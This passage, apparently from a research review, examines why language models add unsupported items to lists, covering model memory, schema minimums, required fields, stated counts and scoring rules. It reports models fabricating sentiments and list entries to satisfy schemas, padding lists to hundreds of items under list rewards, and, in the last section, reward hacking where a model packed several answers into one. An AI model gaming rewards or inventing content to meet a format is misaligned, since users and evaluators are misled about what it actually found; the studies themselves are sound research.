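More recent work suggests that a model's internal state may encode a rough answer length before the model writes anything. Merzouk, Carpov and colleagues (2026), in *How Much is Left?*, trained a linear probe, which is a weighted sum of a model's internal values, to predict an answer's length in tokens from the model's state at the end of the prompt. On five sets of ordinary questions and problems, the probe's average error was 57% to 88% of the error from always guessing the median length. For Llama-3.1-8B on trivia questions, for example, the probe was off by 44 tokens on average,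 and the constant guess by 58.

On a set of math problems, a predictor that used only the prompt's length and wording achieved about half of the probe's improvement, so the probe may partly be detecting simple cues in the question. But the signal also influences the answer. When Merzouk and colleagues shifted Llama's internal state along the probe's direction on the same problems, the answers became longer or shorter accordingly.

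If lists work the same way, the question alone could make the model likely to list about eight risk factors, because lists of risk factors in its training data tend to be about that long. The probability of stopping, s in the earlier formula, would then still be low after the fifth item. Memory would cause extra items by setting the length of the list as well as by supplying candidates.

This is again an inference, because the probe predicted tokens rather than list items, and a guideline in the prompt could change the expected length. The estimate also changes as the model writes. In Qwen3-4B it rose by an average of 73 tokens at the word "Wait", which often marks where a model starts to reconsider its answer.

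### What recent models list from memory

For the ListQA benchmark, Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran gave 34 much newer models 9,045 questions without documents. Some questions ask for a plain list, and others also ask for details of each item, such as the result of an award nomination. GPT-5.4 had the best overall F1 without extended reasoning, at 36.5 out of 100. Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 60.7 with extended reasoning.

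Plain lists are the closest to the falls example. A selection of the results for them is below.

| Model | F1 | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, with extended reasoning | 67.7 | 66.5 | 59.9 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, with extended reasoning | 63.7 | 54.9 | 59.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, with extended reasoning | 46.2 | 45.9 | 42.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 43.0 | 41.9 | 38.9 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 36.7 | 34.5 | 34.1 |

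The precision and recall figures come from a text search, which misses correct answers that are worded differently. F1 comes from a language model that judges meaning, so F1 can be higher than both. Even allowing for this, wrong items are common. About a third of the items from Gemini 3.1 Pro and about two thirds of those from DeepSeek V3.1 had no match in the answer key. Extended reasoning helped Claude Opus 4.6 only a little.

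Many wrong items probably fit the topic but fail a condition in the question. When asked which films won the Silwerskerm Award for Best Feature Film, a South African prize, between 2017 and 2022, a model listed three of the four winners and added *Wonderlus*, which was nominated but did not win. Similarly, Parkinson's disease is related to falls but is not in the guideline.

However, the scores do not isolate the effect of memory, because the prompt specified 3 to 10 items and the benchmark gives no credit for declining to answer. These conditions encouraged a model that could recall only two of the answers to add a third.

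What a model adds from memory probably also depends on how well its training data covers the topic. *Predictable Confabulations* (2026) found that the quality of models' recall of scholarly references rose along an S-shaped curve with model size and the amount of training data on the topic. These two factors explained about 60% of the variation across 16 models. Models at the low end of the curve fabricated references from templates, while further increases made little difference at the high end.

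If medical knowledge follows the same pattern, a model asked about falls, which have a large literature, would mostly add true items such as Parkinson's disease, while a model asked about a rare disorder would add more false ones. A reviewer who checks the extra items against general medical knowledge would then catch many of the errors about rare disorders but few of those about falls.

### Training that changes the balance

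If memory and documents compete, training should be able to change how much a model relies on each. In *Instruction Tuning with and without Context*, Lee, Yoon and colleagues (2026) took three base models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and trained two versions of each to follow instructions. They trained one version with relevant text alongside the examples, and the other with only the instructions and responses.

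The versions trained with context were more accurate by an average of 5.5 percentage points across 11 datasets when the prompt included documents at test time. The benefit was especially large on questions whose documents contradict common knowledge. On one such set, the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B rose from 60.7% to 72.3%. But on Natural Questions, a standard set of search questions, the same model's accuracy fell slightly, from 48.0% to 46.2%.

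The training also changed what the models attended to. The version trained with context gave its highest attention weight to the documents for 60.6% of the tokens it wrote, compared with 23.6% for the version trained without context, which attended most often to its own earlier output. That could matter for lists, because Yan and Jia found that earlier answers promote further ones.

Lee and colleagues also compared each version's internal states with and without documents in the prompt. The average similarity was 0.83 for the version trained without context and 0.55 for the one trained with it, where 1 means the documents make no difference. When they removed the documents, the version trained with context gave less accurate answers. It had come to depend more on the documents and less on memory.

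The test that comes closest to counting extra items uses pictures. Lee and colleagues built image-description models on top of both versions and tested them on a benchmark called AMBER. They measured the share of objects in a description that are not in the picture, which corresponds to extra items, and the share of objects in the picture that the description mentions, which corresponds to recall.

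| Base model | Extra objects, without context | Extra objects, with context | Objects covered, without context | Objects covered, with context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 9.3% | 7.3% | 47.8% | 48.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.1% | 8.6% | 53.8% | 54.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 8.5% | 7.2% | 49.1% | 52.9% |

In all three models, training with context reduced the number of extra objects without reducing the number of real ones. Most of the extra objects remained, so either they had other causes or this training only partly weakened the influence of memory.

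Cohen, Lechtenbörger and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledgeless Language Models*, tried to prevent models from learning the facts. They trained small models from scratch on text in which software had replaced names with placeholders such as "PERSON184", and trained matching models on the original text for comparison. The software also masked the names in the test questions and documents, then restored them in the answers.

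The models trained on masked text could recall almost no facts without documents, but they did better than the ordinary models when given passages from a Wikipedia search. At 1.7 billion parameters, the masked model's accuracy on Natural Questions was 44.9%, compared with 35.7% for the ordinary model. The masked model also abstained on 19% of the questions, compared with 11% for the ordinary model.

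The improvement was largest when the search failed to find the passage with the answer. In those cases, the masked model's F1 was 62.7 and the ordinary model's was 54.3, compared with 89.4 and 86.1 when the passage was present. This is expected if an ordinary model fills the gap from memory when the passage is missing. Cohen and colleagues also trained models on text damaged in other ways, such as by shuffling names or masking random words. Those models improved only marginally, so the facts missing from the training text seem to have made the difference.

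This is good evidence that stored facts cause some unsupported answers, but it comes from small models and questions that mostly have a single answer. Another limitation is that the masking covered names of people, places, organizations and similar names, but not diseases, so a model trained this way could still learn that Parkinson's disease leads to falls.

### What would count against this view

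If nearly all extra items are in the documents, few can come from the model's memory. In Qian's study of cyberattack reports, only 1.2% of the weighted sample had no support in the text. Someone who thinks extra items come from memory can reply that a model knows many general risk factors for falls but few of the vulnerabilities that a particular group might have exploited. If so, unsupported items should be much more common in answers about familiar topics than about new or specialized ones. An equally low rate for both would be strong evidence against the memory explanation.

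Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran measured large gains when they added the source page to the prompt, which rules out an extreme version of this explanation, in which documents do little to limit what models add from memory. Models that scored higher from memory also didn't consistently score lower with the page, so knowing a lot evidently doesn't prevent a model from following a document. Of the nine models tested, Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest both from memory and with the page. Gemma 4 31B scored well below GPT-5.4 mini from memory but above it with the page.

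The view also implies that the model would produce the extra items without the guideline. If a model adds Parkinson's disease and high cholesterol when it has the guideline, but names neither in repeated attempts from memory, its stored knowledge of falls is probably not the source.

The weaker claim, that memory affects which of the document's background mentions models list, is harder to refute. But Qian's test with fake vulnerabilities showed that memory is not always necessary even for that. A direct test would add a sentence to the guideline naming Parkinson's disease and kidney stones as common reasons for referral to the clinic. If models listed the two equally often, the mention alone would be enough to explain the error. If they listed Parkinson's disease far more often, knowledge from training would have to be part of the explanation.

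## The case that the request itself asks for too many items

If a developer at the hospital writes a schema that requires at least eight risk factors in every list, and the falls guideline names only five, a model that follows the schema has to add three. On this view, many extra items arise because people write prompts and schemas before they know what each document contains. When they ask for more items than a document has, the model adds others to reach the required number.

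The request would explain how many items a model lists, but not which ones. The three additions could still come from the document, such as anticoagulants from the guideline's paragraph on injuries, or from the model's memory, such as Parkinson's disease, so this view is compatible with the previous two. It is also easier to test, because a researcher can change the number in a prompt without changing the document or the model. If the view is right, asking for more items should lengthen the list, but mainly when the document has too few correct items to meet the number.

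### Minimums and required fields in practice

In a JSON schema, the keyword "minItems" sets the smallest number of entries a list may have. Barali and Paudel searched 9,542 schemas from real projects and found that 7.7% require at least one entry in some list of text or records, while only 0.3% require two or more.

Required fields, which must have a value in every reply, can create the same pressure. OpenAI's *Structured Outputs* guide describes a feature that makes models follow a schema exactly. Developers must mark every field as required, although they can let a field hold "null", the JSON value for no content. OpenAI warns that the model always tries to follow the schema and may hallucinate if the input is unrelated to it. It suggests telling the model to return empty values in that case.

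According to Anthropic's *Structured outputs*, the equivalent guide for Claude models, each request can have up to 24 optional fields. If a schema is too complex, the guide advises developers to make fields required where possible. The service enforces a minimum list length only if it is 0 or 1. For a larger minimum, such as eight, most of the company's software helpers move the number into the field's description, where the model reads it but can still return fewer entries. In one example, the input contains an invoice number, a date and a total, but the schema also requires a customer name. The request doesn't tell the model that an empty string would satisfy the schema.

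### The experiment with minimum counts

Barali and Paudel used 558 real documents to test the effect of requesting a minimum number of items. The models had to list, for example, the requests in an email, the items on a receipt, the medications in a case report or the people in a Wikipedia sentence. The number of correct items in each document, *n*, ranged from zero to six. The prompts asked for *k* items, where *k* was 1, 3 or 5. If *k* is larger than *n*, a list of *k* items must include at least *k* − *n* incorrect ones.

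In the email described earlier, where a model listed the sign-off "Thanks, Alan" as a request, the sender asks only one question. So *n* is 1, and the minimum of three leaves two entries that no request can fill. Recall is 1, precision is 1/3 and the excess is 2. Simple automatic checks would accept the list because it is valid JSON, meets the minimum and contains only text from the email. A correct reply would have given the question alone, or the question and two placeholders such as "N/A".

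They picked this email to illustrate the error, so it isn't evidence of how often it happens. To measure the frequency, they ran eight open-weight models, with 0.8 to 32 billion parameters, on every document under eight versions of the request. A "shown" minimum appears in the prompt's schema, but the model can still return fewer entries. An "enforced" minimum uses the same prompt, but constrained decoding also stops the model from closing the list before it reaches that minimum.

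The table covers cases in which the document had fewer correct items than the request asked for, with *k* at 3 or 5. A list is over-long if it has more than *n* entries, not counting placeholders and repeats.

| Request | Over-long lists | Correct items missed |
|---|---|---|
| No count | 34.5% | 17.0% |
| "Up to *k*" in words | 42.7% | 20.0% |
| "Exactly *k*" in words | 50.9% | 21.6% |
| Maximum shown in the schema | 35.7% | 20.9% |
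| Minimum shown in the schema | 55.4% | 18.2% |
| Minimum shown, with a line saying fewer is fine | 31.0% | 24.3% |
| Minimum enforced | 90.1% | 8.6% |
| Minimum enforced, with "N/A" allowed | 51.0% | 13.6% |

Showing the model a minimum number of items raised the share of over-long lists by about 20 percentage points, and enforcing that minimum made nearly all lists over-long. Much of the second increase is automatic because the software requires the spare entries, but it doesn't determine their content. A model could have written "none found" in them, yet only 4.0% of the lists under an enforced minimum reported a shortage without also being over-long.

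Before the full run, Barali and Paudel registered five comparisons as their main tests. Four measure the difference in list length between two requests for the same model and document, so errors that the model makes under both requests cancel out.

| Comparison | Average difference |
|---|---|
| Shown minimum of 5 instead of 3 | 0.61 more entries |
| Shown minimum instead of no count | 0.62 more entries |
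| Shown minimum instead of shown maximum | 1.11 more entries |
| "Exactly *k*" instead of "up to *k*" | 0.10 more entries |
| "N/A" allowed under an enforced minimum | 0.54 fewer excess entries per entry that cannot be correct |

All five differences are too large to be due to chance. When the minimum rose by two entries, from 3 to 5, the models added only 0.61 on average. The figure of 1.11 overstates the effect of a minimum, because setting a maximum also shortened lists by 0.49 entries compared with giving no count.

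Showing the models a minimum number of entries clearly lengthened the lists of six of the eight, by between 0.26 entries for Olmo 3.1 32B and 1.68 for Gemma 4 31B. Gemma's share of over-long lists rose from 14.4% to 62.5%. The two exceptions were the smallest models. One of them often wrote its answer inside a copy of the schema, and the scoring software treated those replies as empty lists, which pulled the averages down. Across the other seven models, showing the minimum raised the share of over-long lists from 35.0% to 59.8%.

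### Whether the minimum is the cause

A schema with a minimum demands extra entries, but it also shows the model a number, and any number might lengthen a list. Barali and Paudel therefore tested a maximum, which puts the same number in the same place. The maximum raised the share of over-long lists by only about one percentage point, but it also caused the models to miss more of the correct items.

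Another control used documents with at least *k* correct items, so a model could meet the minimum without listing incorrect ones. With these documents, showing the minimum shortened lists slightly, by 0.15 entries. The minimum therefore lengthened lists only when the document had fewer than *k* correct items.

The most common minimum in real schemas is one item. When the request gave no count, the models still listed something for 34.9% of the 105 documents that had no correct items. Showing the models a minimum of one raised that to 42.3%, and enforcing the minimum raised it to 82.4%. A developer who adds "at least one" only to avoid empty lists would therefore get many lists of incorrect items.

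A model might list too many items from some hard documents under any request. To exclude those cases, Barali and Paudel also analyzed only the lists that had exactly the right length when the request gave no count. Of these, 35.2% became too long when the request showed a minimum, compared with 5.0% when it showed a maximum. They added this analysis after the run, but it agrees with the registered controls.

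### What the added entries contain

When the model was shown a minimum number of items, 62.9% of the extra entries were background mentions, although some of these were fragments that were clearly not answers. For example, Qwen3.5-9B listed the one item purchased on a receipt, then added "SUB TOTAL" and "GRAND TOTAL". Another 7.5% were parts of a correct item that the model had split in two. The labelling software classed 29.5% as invented, but it was least reliable on that label, and correcting it with human labels lowers the share to 23.4%.

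When asked for five medications from a case report that named only three, Ministral 3 14B listed the three and invented two more, a contrast agent and a sedative, each followed by "if applicable". Doctors might well use these drugs in procedures like the patient's, so they probably came from the model's own knowledge. That would also explain how Parkinson's disease got onto a list of eight risk factors for falls.

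The mixture was almost the same with no count, at 64.6% background mentions and 29.8% inventions. Showing the models a minimum therefore led them to make more of the same kinds of errors. When the minimum was enforced, however, 79.6% of the extra entries were background mentions and only 9.9% were inventions, so models that had to keep writing mostly copied more of the document.

A developer might try to remove the padding by checking that each entry occurs in the document. When the request shows a minimum number of items, 46.6% of the extra entries pass this check. Nearly all inventions fail, but about two thirds of the background mentions and about half of the split items pass. The other background mentions fail because the model reworded them. Rewording also causes the check to reject about a fifth of the correct entries.

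### Retrying a short list

Many programs check each reply against the schema and send a failing reply back to the model with the error message. OpenAI suggests validating replies, and possibly retrying, when using an older feature that guarantees only valid JSON. Barali and Paudel retried once whenever a readable list was shorter than the minimum shown to the model. They report the effect for cases where the document had too few items to meet that minimum.

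| Model | Over-long before the retry | Over-long after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 10.0% | 69.0% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 11.2% | 44.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 14.0% | 78.3% |
| Ministral 3 14B | 21.5% | 81.6% |

Most of the lists that failed the minimum were not over-long, although a list can be both. For example, if the document has one correct item and the schema requires three, a list of two has one entry too many and still fails. The error message repeated the minimum and gave the model no new information about the document, so the model could fix the error only by adding entries.

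Retrying also favors padded lists. The program accepts a list padded to eight risk factors because it meets the hospital's minimum, but rejects the guideline's five and prompts the model again. Each retry gives the model another chance to pad the list. A message that also allowed fewer entries might avoid this, but the experiment did not include one.

### Letting the model return fewer items

If asking for a minimum number of items causes models to pad their lists, telling them they may list fewer should reduce the padding. Barali and Paudel added a line adapted from a real extraction prompt: "If the document contains fewer than k, list all available ones." The share of over-long lists fell from 55.4% to 31.0%, slightly below the rate when the prompt gave no count. But the models also became too cautious, missing 24.3% of correct items, up from 18.2%.

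The line worked better for some models than for others. Qwen3.5-27B still produced over-long lists 42.2% of the time, compared with 23.1% with no count. Four larger models that Barali and Paudel ran on commercial services also still wrote lists 0.30 to 0.53 entries longer than they did with no count. A developer who controls the schema would do better to delete the minimum than to keep it and add an exception.

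An escape value is a permitted entry that means "no answer", such as "N/A" or null. It matters most under an enforced minimum, where the model cannot return a shorter list. Allowing "N/A", and telling the model when to use it, cut the share of over-long lists from 90.1% to 51.0%. The two smallest models hardly used it and still padded more than 80% of their lists. Ministral 3 14B's share of over-long lists fell from 97.2% to 24.3%, but the share of correct items it missed rose from 9.9% to 29.4%, so it seems to have written "N/A" where it could have given an answer.

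Escape values such as null can look more or less worthwhile depending on how a benchmark scores empty fields. *ExtractBench* counts null as correct when the document has no value for a field, and an invented value there lowers both precision and recall, so a model scores better by leaving such fields empty. Null in a field that does have a value also lowers both, so a model that filled every field with null would score badly.

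### A required field with no true answer

*PhantomFill* (Usman, 2026) removes the true answers altogether. In the main test, a model sees a social media post with, for example, 12,400 likes and 870 replies, but not the text of the replies, and must report how people are reacting. Nothing in the input supports an answer, so any definite claim about the reaction is a fabrication.

Usman asked for the answer in three formats:

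- a few sentences of prose, in which the model can explain that it has no replies to read
- a schema in which every field accepts an escape value, either "insufficient_evidence" or null
- a schema with required fields and no escape value, which asks for a sentiment from a closed set of choices, a list of themes with a minimum length, and a representative quote

The post and the question stayed the same throughout. Each of the thirteen models answered 40 times in each format, except Claude Opus 4.8, which answered 53 times in each of the two JSON formats. Software scored the JSON answers by checking for escape values, and a language model judged the prose. Results for six of the models are below.

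| Model | Fabrication in prose | With escape values | With required fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2% | 0% | 100% |
| Gemma 4 e4B | 65% | 92% | 100% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 88% | 60% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 95% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98% | 90% | 90% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 9% | 13% |

GPT-5.5 fabricated a reaction in all 40 answers with required fields, in one of 40 prose answers, and in none of the answers with escape values. Forty trials is a small sample, but the difference is far too large to be chance. The model could evidently detect the lack of evidence, since it reported this in prose, but it still filled in the required fields.

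Usman concludes that the format causes the fabrication, noting that ten of the thirteen models fabricated 100% of the time with required fields. For most of them, the format can explain only a little of this, because seven of the nine open-weight models already fabricated at least 88% of the time in prose. GPT-5.5 provides nearly all the evidence for the conclusion. The low rate for Claude Opus 4.8 came mainly from replies that broke the schema instead of filling it, and a program would treat those replies as failures.

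An escape value also helps only if the model uses it. Constrained decoding forced five open-weight models, with 3 to 14 billion parameters, to follow a schema that included escape values. In all 203 trials they fabricated an answer, never choosing the escape value for the sentiment, the themes or the quote. They did choose it 12 times for a less important field on how controversial the post was, so the decoder was not preventing them from writing it. Telling models not to infer sentiment was no more dependable. Under the required schema, this instruction had no effect on three of the open-weight models or GPT-5.5, though it worked when they answered in prose.

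### Why closed choices are worst

Usman also used 20 support tickets for phone calls that nobody had transcribed. The schema required the customer's sentiment, a list of main complaints and a quote from the customer. GPT-5.5 invented the sentiment in all 20 cases and complaints in three, but it never invented a quote.

GPT-5.5 was able to write that no quote was available because the quote field accepts any text. The sentiment field, however, accepts only the choices the developer listed, so if none of them means "unknown", every permitted value is a claim about the customer. In one case, GPT-5.5 chose "frustrated" after reading that the ticket had high priority and that the customer had called three times before.

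Usman groups lists that have a minimum length with closed choices, as fields that leave no room for a disclaimer. GPT-5.5's result of three in 20 does not fit that grouping well. If the entries are free text, the model can put a disclaimer in one of them. A list of risk factors in the hospital's own words would therefore be safer than a list of medical codes from a closed set, unless the set includes a code for "none". The result is also a reason for caution about Barali and Paudel's experiment with minimum counts. They tested no closed commercial models, and they cite GPT-5.5's result as a sign that such models may pad less.

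Invented values in a closed field are also hard to notice, because they have the right form. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (2026) found that GPT-5.4 produced valid JSON 99.97% of the time, but only 48.6% of its responses were correct in every field. Software that checks only the format would accept nearly all of the incorrect responses.

### A number stated as a fact

The experiments so far built the pressure into a schema, but Yang (2026), in *Prompt Framing Distorts Count-Based Evaluation of LLM Error Detection*, put it in a sentence of the prompt. Six models listed the grammatical errors in 123 short passages by learners of English. An annotator had marked three to seven errors in each. One version of the prompt claimed that the passage had exactly two more errors than the annotator had marked, and another claimed exactly two fewer.

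The two claims differ by four errors. Switching from one to the other changed the number of errors reported by 3.28 to 3.74 for two GPT models and two Claude models, or 82% to 94% of the difference. For two Gemini models, the number changed by only 0.21 and 0.14. Yang does not take this as proof that the Gemini models resist a false number, because they reported too few errors under every prompt.

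In a passage with four marked errors, GPT-4o found only one, "theirselves" for "themselves", when the prompt didn't specify how many there were. When told there were six, it listed that error and five more. Four of the additions were spaces before punctuation marks, but the passage had no such spaces. The fifth was an article that was not needed. GPT-4o missed the other three marked errors both times.

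Models newer than GPT-4o also reached the stated number of errors without finding the right ones. When Yang told the models the true number of errors in a follow-up with 83 passages, a score that compares only the number of errors rose by 0.22 on average, while a score that checks the corrections rose by 0.04. Benchmarks that put the expected number of items in the prompt can therefore make a model look better at finding them than it is.

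Stating a number in the request can also shorten a list. With no number, GPT-5.4 reported an average of 7.3 more errors than the annotator had marked. Given a number that was two too high, it reported exactly that many every time, so the inflated count made its lists shorter and closer to the key. Barali and Paudel found that the phrases "up to *k*" and "exactly *k*" also reduced the average length, mainly by cutting very long lists, but raised the share of lists that were over-long. The models seem to treat the number as a target, shortening longer lists and lengthening shorter ones. For the nurse's question, "list up to eight risk factors" could therefore stop one model at eight when it would have listed twenty, and encourage another to go past five.

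Yang's prompts stated the number of items as a fact about the passage, whereas a schema requires that number in the output. A model might treat the first as true and the second only as an instruction. The experiments cannot distinguish these two effects, but either would add items to the list.

### The objection that models are only following instructions

A critic could argue that the extra entries are not a failure, because the developer asked for at least three and the model returned three. Benchmarks of instruction following score models on meeting this kind of requirement, so a model that returned one entry would break a clear rule.

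Barali and Paudel accept that asking for too many items partly explains the padding. They still count it as an error because the prompt also told the model to list the requests in the email, which conflicts with the schema's minimum when there is only one. They give three reasons why the instruction to list the requests should take priority. First, it concerns the document at hand, while a developer writes the schema once, before seeing any documents. Second, a padded list is wrong yet passes every format check, while the data in a short list is still correct. Third, if the minimum took priority, any filler, even invented text, would count as a good answer.

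In the control experiments, setting a maximum number of items hardly affected the share of over-long lists, setting a minimum didn't raise it when the document had enough items, and most models shortened their lists when told they could. These results show that the minimum causes the padding, but they don't refute the objection that the request itself asks for too many items, because a model that simply followed instructions well would behave the same way.

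The models could have followed both the rule about length and the rule about content. The schema in the email example required three text entries, and "N/A" is text, so the question followed by two "N/A" entries would have met the minimum without presenting "Thanks, Alan" as a request. Yet when the minimum was shown, the models reported a shortage without also making the list too long in only 5.6% of lists. They followed the rule about length at the expense of the rule about content.

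Removing the minimum reduces padding whether the model is following the request or making a mistake, so the distinction matters little to someone building a system. The main result also holds in either case, since it measures only how much the number changed the length of the list.

### Lists that are too long with no count

A requested count explains only part of the problem. When the request gave no count, 34.5% of the lists were still over-long, which is more than half the rate when the request showed a minimum. The rate without a count ranged from 14.4% for Gemma 4 31B to 55.1% for Qwen3.5-2B. Deleting "at least eight" from the hospital's schema would probably help, but many lists would still have extra items.

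Explicit minimums of two or more are also rare in the real schemas that Barali and Paudel searched. Those figures exclude required fields and prompts that state a number in words, so they may understate how often a request calls for too many items. Still, a typical question such as the nurse's contains no number and does not require the model to list more than five items.

Someone defending the view could answer that even a request without a number creates an expectation. "List all the requests" implies that there are some, and probably more than one. Yang's experiment partly tests this by comparing a prompt that asked whether the passage had any errors with one that said it had errors but gave no number. Saying so raised the average count by 0.62 for GPT-5.4 and by 0.55 for Claude Haiku 4.5, and had no reliable effect on the other four models. The increase for GPT-5.4 is small next to the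 7.3 surplus errors it listed in reply to the neutral question. Some of those may have been real faults that the annotator did not mark, but the request had not asked for them.

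## The case that training and scoring reward long lists

Suppose a model has listed the guideline's five risk factors, and there is a 40% chance that the answer key also contains Parkinson's disease. Whether the model should add it depends on the scoring rule. If the score counts only the correct items found, adding the disease never lowers the score and may raise it. If one wrong entry fails the whole list, the model should stop at five. On this view, developers train and select models with scores that penalize omissions more than wrong additions, so the models learn to include doubtful items.

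Scoring, like the wording of a request, can explain how long a list is but not where the extra items come from. If this explanation is right, lists should get longer when the reward ignores wrong entries and shorter when it penalizes them. Experiments with small models support both predictions. Showing that training has had this effect on commercial models is much harder, because companies rarely publish the rewards they use.

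### How the score sets the best length

Each candidate item has some probability p of being in the answer key. Assume that the candidates are independent and that the model estimates p accurately. The list with the highest expected score then depends on the scoring rule.

If answers are scored only on recall, a model does best by listing every candidate, because adding an item never lowers recall and raises it whenever the item is correct.

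Exact match gives a point only if the list is identical to the key. If p is the probability that a candidate is correct, the chance of a point is the product of p for each item the model lists and 1 − p for each item it leaves out. Listing an item is therefore better when its p is above 0.5.

F1 is more permissive. Over many lists, let C be the expected number of correct items, M the number of listed items and N the number of items in the keys, so that F1 is about 2C/(M + N). One more item with probability p adds p to C on average and 1 to M. The new score is

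(2C + 2p) / (M + N + 1)

This is higher than the old score exactly when p is greater than C/(M + N), which is half the old F1. Lipton, Elkan and Narayanaswamy (2014), in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score*, proved more generally that the best cut-off is half the highest F1 the system can achieve. Since F1 cannot exceed 1, the cut-off is never above 0.5.

F1 and exact match can rank answers differently, for example when one candidate has a 0.6 chance of being in the answer key and another, independently, has a 0.4 chance.

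| What the key contains | Probability | F1 if the model lists only the first | F1 if it lists both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both items | 0.24 | 0.67 | 1 |
| Only the first | 0.36 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Only the second | 0.16 | 0 | 0.67 |
| Neither | 0.24 | 0 | 0 |
| Expected F1 | | 0.52 | 0.59 |

Listing both items raises the expected F1 from 0.52 to 0.59 but lowers the chance of an exact match from 0.36 to 0.24. The second item is more likely to be wrong than right, but including it raises the expected F1 because its 0.4 chance of being correct is above the cut-off of about 0.29.

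F1 gives much less reason to pad when the model is doing well. Suppose the model is certain of the guideline's five risk factors, and Parkinson's disease has a 0.4 chance of being a sixth entry in the answer key. Stopping at five gives an expected F1 of 0.964, and adding Parkinson's gives 0.945. With F1 this close to 1, the model should add an item only if its probability is above roughly 0.5, which is nearly the same rule as for exact match. A model whose best achievable F1 is only 0.4 should instead list anything with a probability above 0.2. If models learned to maximize F1, extra items should be most common on hard questions.

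This argument depends on the model's probabilities being accurate, and often they are not. In Qian's study of cyberattack reports, the two cheaper models stated an average confidence of 80 or more out of 100, but only 5% to 32% of their items matched the answer key. Part of the gap exists because the key names only the main items. Even so, a model that assigns an 85% chance of being correct to an item mentioned only as background will list it under exact match as well as under F1, so overconfidence can produce long lists even when nothing rewards them.

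### Scores that favor guessing

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar argument about single answers. Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and none for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so any guess with some chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining. A developer who picks the highest-scoring model will tend to pick one that guesses.

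Their remedy is to state a confidence threshold t in the question and to deduct t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. The expected gain from answering is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is positive exactly when p is greater than t. At a threshold of 0.75, for example, a wrong answer costs three points, so a guess pays only if it is more than 75% likely to be right. The same rule could score each entry in a list. The cut-off would then stay at 0.75 for every model, whereas under F1 it falls for models that do badly.

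The argument applies only partly to lists, because many list benchmarks penalize wrong entries. Exact match gives no credit to a list with any wrong entry, and the FACTS test of grounding fails a response for a single unsupported claim. But an empty list scores zero on F1 whenever the answer key contains anything, so listing the most likely candidate instead can't lower the F1 score, even if every candidate is probably wrong.

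Training on preferences may also encourage long lists. In this training, people or another model compare two answers, and the model learns to produce answers like the preferred one. Singhal, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, found that rewarding length alone reproduced most of the improvement from this kind of training in their experiments. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, found a different length bias in a common algorithm for training models to reason. It divides the penalty for a wrong answer by the answer's length, so each token of a long wrong answer receives a smaller penalty, and wrong answers grow longer. Both findings are only indirect evidence about extra items, because a longer answer could describe the same five risk factors in more detail.

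### Models trained with list rewards

The most direct evidence comes from medicine. In *Single Answer Is Not Enough*, Taveekitworachai, Pongjirapat and colleagues (2025) trained models to answer medical questions with a ranked list of possible answers, as a doctor does when considering several diagnoses. They turned multiple-choice exam questions into open questions, each with one answer in the key. They then used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries answers and training makes the rewarded ones more likely.

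One reward gave full credit if the correct answer appeared anywhere in the list, which is the same as recall when there is only one correct answer. Another divided the credit by the position of the first correct item, so a correct answer in third place earned a third of a point. Under both rules, adding entries after the correct one did not lower the score. The table gives the average number of items per list for six models.

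| Model | Before list training | Credit for the answer anywhere | More credit for a higher position |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenThinker3 7B | 3.1 | 831 | 814 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 3.1 | 808 | 735 |
| m1 7B | 13.4 | 773 | 719 |
| Qwen3 4B | 4.0 | 801 | 5.8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 2.4 | 5.9 | 17.0 |
| AlphaMed 7B | 2.6 | 4.8 | 5.5 |

After training, four of the six models wrote more than 700 items under at least one of the rewards. Lists this long can inflate a model's score. With about 800 items per list, Qwen3 4B included the correct answer for 71.6% of the questions, up from 53.0% before training. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a far larger model, did so for 68.5% with about 3.4 items per list. The reward did not depend on precision, which is about 0.001 for a list of 800 items with one correct answer.

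The 800 entries in these lists included repeats, which software could easily remove. Taveekitworachai and colleagues suggest that the models began to repeat themselves near the end and became less likely to write the token that ends the text. In the earlier formula, this would mean that s fell almost to zero. The correct answer, when present, was between fourth and ninth place on average, so the hundreds of later entries added almost nothing to the reward. However, the reward did not discourage them either.

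Qwen2.5 7B's lists are more like the nurse's list. Under the reward for position, the model wrote an average of 17 items per list, and these were mostly different from one another, so a user could not shorten the lists much by deleting duplicates. The lists included the correct answer for 61.6% of questions, compared with 56.6% under the other reward.

The reward does not fully explain the long lists, because some models wrote very long ones without it. When told to reason before answering, Qwen2.5 7B averaged 186 items before any list training, and MedGemma 4B, a medical model from Google, averaged 483. Another version of Qwen2.5 7B, trained only to imitate worked answers to multiple-choice questions, averaged 142 items when asked for a list. The researchers suspect that models see too few lists in training to learn well when to end one.

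The training prompt also affected list length. Under the reward for including the correct answer anywhere, Qwen2.5 7B averaged 5.9 items, but it averaged 615 when the researchers removed the training prompt's instruction to reason first. The same reward allowed long lists in both cases, so whether the model wrote them depended on other details of the training.

Training on other tasks could keep lists short. AlphaMed had already been trained with reinforcement learning on multiple-choice questions, and its lists stayed at about five items. When the researchers mixed multiple-choice questions into the list training of Qwen2.5 7B, its lists averaged about 10 items under one reward and 5 under the other. Commercial models learn many tasks at once, so a reward that favors long lists in one task may affect them less when other tasks reward brief answers.

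### Hedging in a single answer

One of the experiments asked Qwen2.5 7B for a single answer and rewarded it if the text of the correct answer appeared anywhere in the response, after software had standardized the wording. The model learned to write several answers in the space meant for one, since any of them could earn the point.

Researchers call this reward hacking, which means earning the reward in a way its designers did not intend. The strategy failed in the final evaluation, where the language model judging the answers was told to mark down such responses. The trained model scored 25.2%, down from 43.2% before training.

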